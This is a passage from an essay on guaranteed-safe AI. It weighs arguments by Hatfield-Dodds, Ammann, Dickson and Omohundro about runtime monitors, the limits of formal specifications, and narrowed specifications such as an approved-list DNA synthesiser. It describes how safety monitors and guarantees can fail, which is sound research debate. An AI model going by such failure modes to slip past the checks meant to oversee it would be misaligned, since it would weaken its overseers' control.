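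A monitor can help by checking whether reality still matches the model. Hatfield-Dodds commented under Ammann's essay that such monitoring "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". I think that is too harsh, because the guarantee holds only while the model matches reality, and the monitor checks whether it does. But a monitor may detect a mismatch too late, and the backup needs a model that still holds after the main one has failed.

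Specifications are easier to write for machines with a narrow purpose. Engineers can state limits on a plasma's current and shape in a few lines, but specifying that a program must do no harm anywhere is much harder. A commenter under Dickson's post gives the example of a program whose innocent-looking requests happen to trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every system that the program might affect.

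Advocates often respond by narrowing the specification. Hatfield-Dodds objected that proving a DNA sequence harmless to humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answered that a synthesis machine could refuse any sequence missing from a list that a biosafety board had approved. That is far more realistic to verify, but the machine would also refuse useful new sequences, and the proof wouldn't cover mistakes in the board's list.

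Ammann, a leading advocate of the approach, accepts that it doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what particular people do. The sceptical conclusion therefore largely stands for general-purpose AI in the open world. Power grids and supply chains are better candidates because people understand them well enough to write models. Whether a guarantee for either would be useful depends mostly on how tightly engineers can bound the difference between the model and the real system.
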